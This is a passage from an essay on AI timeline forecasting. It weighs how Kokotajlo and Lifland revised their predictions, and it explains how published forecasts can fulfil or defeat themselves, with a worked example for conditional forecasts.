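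Kokotajlo's median moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all four would have gone in the same direction one time in eight, so this is not strong evidence that he was updating too slowly. He then moved his median earlier in the April update, which began, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A forecaster who updates correctly should expect to revise both ways.

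The April change came partly from new measurements and partly from judgement. METR had published a new version of its time horizons with a faster trend, and newer models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo had also thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers. He lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months on a steady trend at his new estimate of four months per doubling.

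Lifland's earlier record looks more like slow updating. His median moved earlier in every forecast from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years in all. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which means he gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by then.

A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% should reach 50% no more than one time in five. Half of the events given a 50% chance should happen, so if more than a fifth of the forecasts that started at 10% reached 50%, more than 10% of the events would happen. Lifland's rise was therefore somewhat surprising. He wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two tests of AI, and he had earlier discounted short timelines because he thought people working on AI safety were biased towards them.

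Other forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier in the same years for much the same reasons, so checking their records would add less evidence than it seems to. The group also changed the question by assuming that nobody slows AI down, which may explain part of the shift in its forecast since April.

### Forecasts that change the date

Publishing a predicted date for strong AI can change when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its plans, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match its pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early date for strong AI can similarly attract money and researchers, while a late one may discourage investment or make governments complacent.

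A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his group now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments agree to the delay partly because his early dates alarmed them, those dates will look wrong.

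Suppose strong AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows it down and a 10% chance if a government does. Suppose also that the chance of a government acting is half of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. If she publishes 60%, there is a 30% chance that a government acts, and the true probability becomes

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

Her forecast is then too high because she published it. The only number that stays correct after publication is 48%.

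When a forecast encourages what it predicts, more than one number can be correct. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 30% chance of strong AI by a certain date. If investors don't react, the chance might stay at 30%. But if publishing 60% would attract enough investment to raise the chance to 60%, that forecast would also be correct. She can't use calibration to choose between the two, even though her choice affects how likely strong AI is by that date.

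Conditional forecasts avoid much of this problem. The forecaster can publish both the 60% and the 10%, and neither becomes wrong when a government responds. Sarma and colleagues also recommend such forecasts because an official can see from two conditional probabilities how much her own decisions might change the chance of an event. She can learn little about that from a single forecast of 20%.

Investment is harder to handle this way, because it depends on thousands of separate decisions and forecasters often make some of them. When the head of an AI company predicts strong AI by 2028 and raises billions of dollars to build it by then, the prediction is partly a plan, so outsiders should ask how likely the company is to carry it out.
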